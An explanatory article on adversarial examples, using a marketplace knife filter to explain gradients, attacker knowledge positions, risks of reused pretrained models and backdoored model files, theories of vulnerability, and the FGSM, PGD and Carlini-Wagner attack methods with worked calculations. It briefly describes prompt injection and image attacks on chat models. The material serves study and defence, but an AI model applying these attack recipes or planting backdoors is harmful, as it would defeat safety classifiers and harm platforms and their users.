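# Automatically generated adversarial inputs and the risks of third-party pretrained models

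## Classifiers, pretrained models and what an attacker can see

An adversarial input is an input to a machine learning model, such as a photograph or a sentence, that an attacker has altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. Attackers usually compute the alteration, which works best when they have a copy of the model or a closely related one. Such copies are easy to get because many companies now start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large dataset and released, and an attacker can download the same file. Using a pretrained model also creates a separate risk, because the company is trusting whatever the publisher put in the file.

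### Weights, scores, loss and gradient

An online marketplace that wants to keep knives out of its listings might use an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, to label each photograph sellers upload as "knife", "kitchenware" or "other". The classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. It passes these numbers through many layers of multiplications and additions to produce three scores that add up to one, such as 0.92 for knife, 0.06 for kitchenware and 0.02 for other. If knife has the highest score, the marketplace blocks the listing.

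A classifier's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A model small enough for a phone has a few million of them. The weights and a description of the layers (the architecture) make up the whole model, so anyone who has both can run it on their own computer.

Training sets the weights. The developers collect photographs with correct labels and choose a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. With this loss, a photograph of a knife that scores 0.92 for knife has a loss of 0.08, and one that scores 0.10 has a loss of 2.30. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes training as a search for weights that make the loss small. The training program searches using the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight,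 the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of photographs.

The loss J(θ, x, y) depends on the weights θ, the photograph x and the correct label y, so the same calculation can give a slope for the numbers in x as well as those in θ. During training, a developer keeps the photographs fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can use the slope for x to raise the loss by changing the photograph while the weights stay fixed.

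A case small enough to check by hand has a "photograph" of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2), and two weights, w = (2, −1). Multiply and add to get s = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1, and let the score for knife be p = 1/(1 + e^−s), which is 0.73. The picture does show a knife, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The two gradients are:

- with respect to the weights, (p − 1) × x = (−0.16, −0.05)
- with respect to the pixels, (p − 1) × w = (−0.54, 0.27)

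The second line shows that darkening the first pixel or brightening the second would raise the loss. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in those directions lowers the score for knife from 0.73 to 0.67. The second line also contains the weights, w, so someone who does not have them cannot calculate it directly. This is the main reason it matters so much who holds a model's weights.

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, write the general recipe as x′ = x + ε · attack(∇J(θ, x, y)), where ∇J is the gradient, "attack" is any rule that turns the gradient into a change to the picture, and ε keeps the change small. Language models also produce scores, for possible next pieces of text, and their loss works in the same way. But text comes in whole words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot change a word by 0.1 and has to search among substitutes.

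### From a downloaded encoder to a product

Suppose the marketplace has two thousand labelled photographs, far too few to train a good classifier from random weights. Its engineers therefore download MobileNet, a small image network that Google designed for phones and trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Everything in MobileNet except its last layer can serve as an encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers (an embedding) for later parts to use. Pictures of similar things get similar embeddings. MobileNet's last layer uses the embedding to assign the picture to one of ImageNet's thousand categories. The marketplace doesn't need most of those categories, so the engineers replace that layer with a new one that has three outputs.

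The marketplace's engineers then fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on their own photographs. The method that takes the least computation is to freeze the encoder and train only the new layer. In MobileNet V1, an example from Huang and colleagues, a developer can leave all 66 layers unchanged. A more thorough method adjusts every weight, usually by small amounts. Either method produces a downstream model in which nearly all of the arithmetic uses weights from Google's file. The engineers did not choose those weights and would struggle to say what any one of them does.

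MobileNet is a third-party model here, meaning that someone outside the organisation made it. If the marketplace puts the finished classifier inside its phone app to check photographs before sellers upload them, the classifier also becomes a consumer model. That term covers models shipped inside an app or device and models offered to the public ready to run, such as a chat model that a hobbyist runs on a laptop. Running the check on the phone saves time and keeps photographs private, but it also gives a copy of the weights to everyone who installs the app.

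Huang and colleagues tried to measure how often app makers worked like this. They collected 62,822 Android apps from image-related categories of Google Play and found 267 models in the TensorFlow Lite format, spread over 101 apps. They note that most model files in Android apps are neither encrypted nor obfuscated. Of the 267 models, 182 were identical and came straight from a Google software framework. The researchers compared the other 85 with the models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's repository of pretrained models. Their paper gives two different figures for the share with more than 80% structural similarity to a public model, 50.59% in one place and 61.18% in another. The lower figure corresponds to 43 models, 21 of them built on MobileNet. Six of the 43 matched a public model in over 95% of their parameter values, as one would expect from a frozen encoder with a new last layer. These data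 are five years old and cover only one file format, so they show that the practice existed in shipped products but are weak evidence of how common it is now.

### How much reuse there is

Most pretrained models are now shared through model hubs, sites where anyone can download models that others have uploaded. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that a download may contain only weights, or weights with the architecture and sometimes program code. They add that publishers often advertise such models as ready to use, which attracts people with little experience.

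Hugging Face is the hub that matters most here. Digregorio and colleagues put its size at over 2.1 million models in 2025. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 while scanning the whole site for malicious files. Many repositories contain somebody else's weights in compressed or slightly adjusted form, so they are not all distinct models.

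Downloads are far more concentrated than supply. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and about 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder that turns sentences into embeddings. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that it had 255.4 million downloads in a snapshot of 9 July 2026, or 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most-downloaded models. These figures count file retrievals rather than users or products, so a company whose servers fetch the model again at every restart adds to the total each time.

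Counts of derived models are more relevant to inherited weaknesses. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen, about twice as many, in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), but Hugging Face's count seems safer to use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, attributed 21% of them to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models that had been pretrained further and 4% to quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save space. A further 7% went to models made through at least two rounds of derivation.

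*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the hub and found that model cards, the pages on which publishers describe their models, get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. It also found that models in the same family share more traits than unrelated models do. A developer who uses a grandchild of a well-known model therefore gets much of what was in the ancestor, probably with less documentation.

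Nvidia, the chip maker, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), gave the price as $12,930,300,000 and said the hub serves more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies. The parties expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder. He also describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, so after the sale Nvidia would both run the checks on uploaded files and be one of the main uploaders.

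### Four positions an attacker can be in

What a dishonest seller can do to the marketplace's knife filter depends on what the seller has.

An attacker is best placed when they have the classifier's weights, as a seller does after extracting the classifier from the phone app. Attacks that use the weights are called white-box attacks. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the photograph, uses it to alter the photograph, and can try as many versions as necessary without the marketplace noticing. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more strictly, for attackers who also know the training data and training settings. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Researchers make it mainly because a defence should be tested against the worst case.

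If the marketplace keeps the classifier on its own server, the seller can only submit a photograph and see whether the listing goes through. Attacks under this condition are called black-box attacks. Some services return the scores and others only the final label. Scores are more useful to an attacker because he can estimate the gradient, which he cannot compute directly, from how they change as he alters the picture. He can also develop the altered picture on a surrogate model, which is any similar model he has, and hope for transfer, which means that the picture deceives the marketplace's classifier as well.

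Reuse creates a position between these two. The classifier stays on the server, but the seller knows or guesses that its encoder is MobileNet, which is free to download. He lacks the new last layer and any adjustments from fine-tuning, but the rest gives him a far better surrogate than a model picked at random. Attacks with such partial knowledge are usually called grey-box. Huang and Chen (2022) use the term for this case in *Smart App Attack*, where the attacker identifies the pretrained model that an app's model is based on and uses it to build a similar classifier.

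The standard measure of how much the ancestor helps an attacker is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches a stated goal. In the earlier Android study, the goal was to cause any wrong label with a change that two human reviewers could not see. Huang and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on ten app models, using ten photographs for each model. The average success rate was 0.23 when they computed the alterations on the app model's public ancestor, and 0.07 when they used a randomly chosen pretrained model. With ten photographs per model, a single picture changes a result by 0.1, so the ratio of about three to one is rough. The researchers had also identified the ancestors by examining the apps' own files rather than by guessing. The paper's abstract reports success against all ten apps because each gave way to at least one attack, but about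 77% of the attempts that used the ancestor failed.

In all three positions, the attacker alters the photograph and leaves the marketplace's classifier unchanged. In the fourth, he controls the model file that the marketplace downloads. He may have published his own encoder or a tampered copy of a popular one, so he alters the model before the engineers train their last layer or write any of the app. The file may contain code that runs on the engineers' computers when they load it, an attack that needs no photograph. Or the weights may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present in the input. The seller then needs the pattern in his photograph, but he doesn't have to compute a gradient or send queries, because he decided in advance what the pattern would do.

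Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "model control" and treat maliciously built pretrained models as a supply-chain attack, because developers so often build on third-party models. An attacker can also occupy more than one of these positions. Whoever publishes an encoder keeps a copy of its weights, so even if fine-tuning removes the backdoor, the attacker still has the pretrained weights that every product using the encoder started from.

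## What an adversarial example is and why models have them

The knife seller needs a photograph that buyers recognise as a knife but the classifier labels as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing, and the changes they found were often too small to see. Adding random noise to the pictures caused far fewer errors.

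### The definition

Write the original photograph as x, its correct label as c*, and the attacker's change as δ, a list of numbers as long as x. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state the usual two conditions for x + δ:

- argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*, so the class with the highest score is not the correct one
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the size of the change stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget

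The formula leaves out a further condition, that a person looking at x + δ would still give the label c*. Researchers can't put a human judge inside a computation, so they instead pick a budget ε small enough that a person would be unlikely to change their answer.

The bars in ‖δ‖ denote a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a δ of (0.03, −0.01, 0.02), the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.037.

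The two norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. Digital pictures usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255. Suppose an attacker raises all 150,528 numbers in the marketplace's photograph by 1, which nobody would notice. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 1/255, or about 0.004, and its ℓ2 norm is about 1.52. Changing just one number from 0 to 255 gives a norm of 1 by either measure. The faint change to the whole picture is therefore smaller than the single-number change in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2.

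An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every number by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Salvatore and colleagues call this the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed 0.25, eight times as much, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, because each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits easily.

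An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. The knife seller's attack is untargeted, because "kitchenware" and "other" both get his listing through. If he wanted the marketplace to block a rival's spoons, he would need the label "knife", and the attack would be targeted. Targeted attacks are harder when there are a thousand classes, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack it refers to.

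Defenders report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly for every δ within the budget. Researchers can't try every δ, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might make the model mislabel more pictures.

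### Other ways a model goes wrong

A classifier that labels a photograph of a palette knife as "other" has made an ordinary error, because nobody altered the picture to cause it. If the training photographs all had white backgrounds and sellers start photographing knives on dark cloth, the classifier will make more errors overall. This is a shift in the data, which also involves no attacker.

In poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, slipping altered or mislabelled photographs into the training set so that the model learns the wrong thing. An adversarial example doesn't change the training set or the weights.

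A backdoor trigger is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, because both involve submitting an altered photograph to a trained model. But a trigger should have little effect on a copy of the model without the backdoor, whereas an adversarial example exploits weaknesses that arise even when nobody has tampered with the training.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which text in the input carries instructions that the model follows in place of its developer's. The model reads the text correctly but should not obey it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with its own attack on commercial chat models that accept images. The attack slightly alters photographs so that a model describes, for example, a different person from the one its users see. The error is in how the model perceives the image,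 so training it to refuse bad requests would not help. The distinction is not always clear, because other researchers have used the same kind of computed alteration to make a model break its rules. In those cases the picture may have no correct label, and the definition of an adversarial example above doesn't strictly apply.

### Hard cases

Suppose the seller puts a bright sticker on the blade. The pixels under it change by far more than the budget of 8/255, although every buyer still sees a knife. It seems sensible to count this as an adversarial example with a limit on how much of the picture the attacker may cover, rather than on how much each pixel may change. Researchers usually call it an adversarial patch. Zhang and colleagues concede that in practice stickers and other crude methods often achieve the same ends, because many attackers don't need to hide the alteration.

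A knife painted to look like a comb might fool both the classifier and the marketplace's human moderators. That is a disguise, and it fails the condition about the human judge. Some computed examples may be closer to disguises than their makers intended. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people agreed with the labels machines had given to adversarial images well above chance, for two methods of making the images. But people can match the machine's label more often than they would by guessing and still identify most of the images correctly when asked what they show.

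A useful test from Zhang and colleagues is to name the observer and say what that observer should take the input to be. For the knife seller, the observer is the buyer, who must recognise the knife for it to sell.

With a large enough budget, the formula can count a change as a success even if it alters the true answer, because the formula compares the model's answer with the label of the original photograph. If the seller edits out the blade and leaves only a handle, "other" is correct, but the formula would still count the edited photograph as a success. A small ε prevents this, but somebody has to check by eye that it is small enough for the pictures in question. The formula also excludes some changes that no human would notice. For example, shifting the whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes the numbers along the edge of the blade by much more than 8/255.

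Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST digits, and it assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35% of them. These mistakes are not adversarial examples, because the noise was not made by altering an original image and had no correct label.

### The linear explanation

Researchers disagree about why models have adversarial examples. They first attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the examples lie in rare pockets scattered among ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, and that a linear model with enough input dimensions is bound to be vulnerable.

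Take a grey picture of 10,000 pixels and a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "knife", and this picture scores 2. The budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or 0.0314. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.0314 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, but all 10,000 push the same way:

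10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0314 = 3.14

The score falls from 2 to −1.14, and the model no longer outputs "knife". Changing each pixel's brightness by six steps would have been enough.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.0314. Every pixel changes by as much as before, but the effects mostly cancel, because the typical size of a sum of random pluses and minuses grows with the square root of their number:

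√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.0314

The score typically stays between 1.97 and 2.03. Noise would need to reach about 64 times its typical size to flip the answer, which will not happen by chance. In general, for n inputs with weights of average size m, a chosen perturbation moves the score by εmn. When the weights are all the same size, as they are here, random noise moves it by about εm√n. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the score about √n times as far, which is 100 times in this case and 388 times for the marketplace's colour photograph. This is why a model can classify grainy pictures well but fail on carefully altered ones.

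The theory also gives an attack that takes little compute, the fast gradient sign method, which treats a network as if it were linear and changes the input in one step. On a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It also produced error rates on nonlinear networks of 89.4% on MNIST at ε = 0.25 and 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1. These values of ε are large by today's standards, so the results are better evidence that the attack changes inputs in an effective direction than that invisible changes fool networks. A control experiment fits the theory well. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

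They also tested strongly nonlinear networks, built from units that respond only near a particular point. These still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but their average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the more linear network. But such networks are hard to train and generalise poorly.

The worked case doesn't fully explain why the attack succeeds. With these weights, about as many positive as negative, a picture could score as high as 50 if its bright pixels all fell on positive weights. A score of 2 is therefore already close to zero, and the attack succeeds partly because real pictures line up so weakly with the weights. Having many inputs doesn't by itself guarantee this weak alignment. Tanay and Griffin made a related objection in 2016, as Salvatore and colleagues recount. They argued that linearity is not a sufficient explanation, and that adversarial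 examples arise because the boundary between classes is tilted so that it passes close to the data.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces, and the calculation is exactly linear only inside one piece. If the theory held literally, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece. The study found that the line between them crosses many pieces, significantly more than a line in a random direction. I don't expect a strict version of the theory to survive this, but neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and then the sum above still roughly works. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks which take many small steps beat the single-step attack, which would already be the best possible on a truly linear model.

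### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models have adversarial examples because images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do correlate with the correct label. A classifier is trained to use whatever predicts the label, so it learns these patterns as well as visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then fool it by altering the faint patterns without changing the visible features.

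"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is above zero. It is robust if it still agrees on average after the attacker makes the most damaging change δ allowed, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is also above zero. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered pictures, but a small δ can destroy or reverse its link with the label.

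In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary trained classifier. They took a training picture of, say, a dog, chose another class such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until the classifier answered "cat". They then labelled the altered picture "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the resulting collection looks mislabelled to any human. They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on untouched pictures with the correct labels.

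| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is lower but more impressive, because in that version every dog was labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would therefore call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new classifiers must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real cats.

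They also ran the reverse experiment. They took a network trained on adversarial examples and rebuilt each training picture to keep mainly the features that network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training itself makes models vulnerable.

Ilyas and colleagues report two objections to their own work. Gabriel Goh found that some visible information leaks into the version with random classes and accounts for a small part of its accuracy. Visible shapes still can't explain the accuracy in the fixed version, because there they point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.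 So at least some adversarial examples are not features in this sense, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes.

The cause of these weaknesses matters to anyone choosing between a downloaded encoder and one trained from scratch. If the cause is faint patterns in the data, two companies that train on similar photographs will share weaknesses even if they train separately. Weaknesses of the kind Nakkiran constructed are specific to one set of weights, so a company could avoid them by using different weights.

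Researchers also dispute whether the faint patterns are properties of the objects. If knife sellers happened to photograph their goods with one brand of phone, the grain of its camera would predict "knife", but few people would call that grain a feature of knives. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) addresses this question by comparing robust and non-robust features across different ways of training a model. Ilyas and colleagues had relied on classifiers trained with labels, and a pattern that helps only such classifiers would look more like a shortcut than a property of the objects.

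### Theory from 2025 and 2026

One theory attributes adversarial examples to the large number of values in each input. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points of a large region lie close to its edge, so most pictures in a class should be close to one that the model misclassifies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental support for this and extends the argument to targeted attacks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers image networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the broader claim in its title. A network with random weights has learned no features, so if it has adversarial examples, patterns in the data can't fully explain them. The number of input values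 can't fully explain them either, because Salvatore and colleagues list networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 71% on CIFAR-10, where every picture has 3,072 values.

Their own proposed explanation concerns the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident, then estimated how many independent directions the samples spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real pictures of one class spread over only about 10. A set that spreads over almost every direction is close to every input, including pictures of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets that spread over fewer directions, though even the best network's sets spread over about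 250. CLIP, a public encoder that matches pictures with captions, had the same problem, and a gibberish caption gave as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".

I suspect that part of the correlation comes from the method. The samples start as random noise, which already spreads over every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples still look high-dimensional because they have barely moved, so the measurement partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. The simplified geometric model also doesn't reach the small distances of real attacks. It reduces the squared distance from a random picture to the class from about 500 to about 50, whereas a perturbation limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture allows a squared distance of only 3. In the real networks, however, the measured distance did fall towards zero as the sets grew.

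*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains adversarial examples by an effect similar to the sum over 10,000 pixels, but inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Activating one feature therefore activates others a little, and an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once so that these small effects add up to a large change in a chosen feature. On this view, the relabelled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues taught the new classifiers something because the alterations contained mixtures of useful features.

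Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, with one marked exception, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could only measure superposition indirectly. A many-step attack raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. They found signs that adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet18 too, but they could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether its vulnerability would change too.

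## Computing an adversarial example from the gradient

A knife seller who has the classifier's weights can compute the gradient, which consists of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in his photograph. He then needs a rule for turning these slopes into a change that stays within the budget ε. The simplest rule takes a single step. Other methods take many small steps or search for the smallest change that produces the label he wants.

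### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). After a small change δ, the loss is roughly its old value plus each slope times the change in that number:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and +ε. The terms don't affect one another, so he can deal with them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε, and where it is negative, the best is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in this way:

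x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each slope by +1, −1 or 0, so a pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel separately, because moving one pixel less does not let the others move more. Under an ℓ2 budget, the pixels share one limit, and the attacker does best to change them in proportion to their slopes, with δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes this variant. Software usually then clips the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, because a brightness of 252 cannot rise to 260.

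For a targeted attack, the seller replaces the correct label with the one he wants and subtracts the sign step, which lowers the loss for that label.

For the two-pixel "photograph" from earlier, with weights (2, −1) and gradient (−0.54, 0.27), the approximation with ε = 0.1 predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × (0.54 + 0.27) = 0.081. The actual rise is 0.090. The step is still the best one available, because the loss in that model depends only on the weighted sum of the pixels, and no other change within the budget lowers that sum further.

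This assurance does not hold for deep networks, because the gradient describes the loss only close to x, whereas FGSM jumps straight to the edge of the budget. According to the 2018 survey, FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for values of ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one does, so an ideal attack should do much better with a budget sixteen times as large. The nearly flat error rate suggests that a single long step often passes over adversarial examples closer to x.

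### Projected gradient descent

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Its score is x₁ · x₂, and a negative score means "knife". The attacker starts at (0.2, −0.15), where the score is −0.03, and wants to make the score positive by changing each input by at most 0.25.

The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the gradient of the score is (−0.15, 0.2). To raise the score, the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. One full sign step takes him to (−0.05, 0.10), where the score is −0.005, and the attack fails. The linear approximation had predicted −0.03 + 0.25 × (0.15 + 0.20) = 0.0575. It leaves out the product of the two changes, −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625, which keeps the score negative. A single step of 0.17 would have worked, because it lands at (0.03, 0.02), where the score is positive, but the attacker cannot determine the right length from the gradient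 alone.

Suppose he takes steps of 0.1 instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.2, −0.15) | −0.03 |
| 1 | (−0.15, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.05) | −0.005 |
| 2 | (−0.05, 0.1) | (0, 0.05) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.05, 0) | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.005 |
| 4 | (0.05, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.15), projected to (0.2, 0.10) | 0.02 |

The attack succeeds at the third step. By then x₂ has become positive, so the slope for x₁ has changed sign and x₁ begins to increase. An attacker who computes the gradient only once, at the start, cannot detect this change.

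The fourth step shows the projection. It would take x₂ to 0.15, but the budget only permits values from −0.40 to 0.10, so the attacker moves x₂ back to 0.10. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means no more than clipping each number to its permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the whole procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), as

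xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size, t counts the steps and Π is the projection onto the permitted region. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing, since raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the sign step in this way. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point within the budget and studied where the runs ended.

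The result can depend on the starting point. If the attacker in the example continues, he reaches (0.45, 0.10), where the score is 0.045, the highest the budget allows. If he starts from (0, −0.35), the same procedure takes him to (−0.05, −0.40), where the score is only 0.02. Every small permitted move from there lowers the score, so he is stuck. The usual remedy is to run the attack from several random points and keep the best result.

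Mądry and colleagues found many such traps in real networks, as they had expected. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test pictures, and the runs ended at points far apart. But the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will find much better adversarial examples than PGD does. The evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they accept that an isolated point with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach it.

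More steps make the attack stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all at 8/255. Testing that network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the outcome instead, a target label t, and search for the smallest change that produces it. They minimise

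‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The function f measures how far the picture is from getting the label t, and the constant c sets how much weight f has relative to the first term.

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of f. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, its logit, and a last operation called softmax turns the logits into scores that add up to one. Logits of 5.0 for knife, 2.3 for kitchenware and 1.2 for other give the familiar 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Carlini and Wagner work with the logits, Z:

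f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

If the seller wants "kitchenware", f starts at 5.0 − 2.3 = 2.7, which is the lead of the highest-scoring other label over kitchenware. It falls as that lead shrinks and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, raising kitchenware's score further gains nothing, so the rest of the search goes into making the change smaller. A seller who wants a safety margin sets κ higher, and the search then continues until kitchenware leads by κ.

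Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 targeted attacks. With randomly chosen targets and their preferred way of keeping pixels in range, three versions succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time, and all three used the softmax outputs directly. The version above succeeded every time. Softmax outputs barely change when the network is confident, so the slope is close to zero near the original picture. The ordinary training loss also did poorly, although it always found an adversarial example. It was hundreds of thousands of times steeper near the adversarial example than near the original, so no single c suits both places. If c is large enough to get the search moving, the search later heads straight for the target label regardless of how much the picture changes.

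The attacker repeats the search, adjusting c each time, to find the smallest value that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner also make sure the result is a valid image. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w instead of clipping pixels after each step. At the end, they round pixels to whole brightness levels. Rounding can undo a very faint change, so if the attack stops working, they adjust single pixels until it works again. On ImageNet, they could make the Inception v3 network mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one brightness level.

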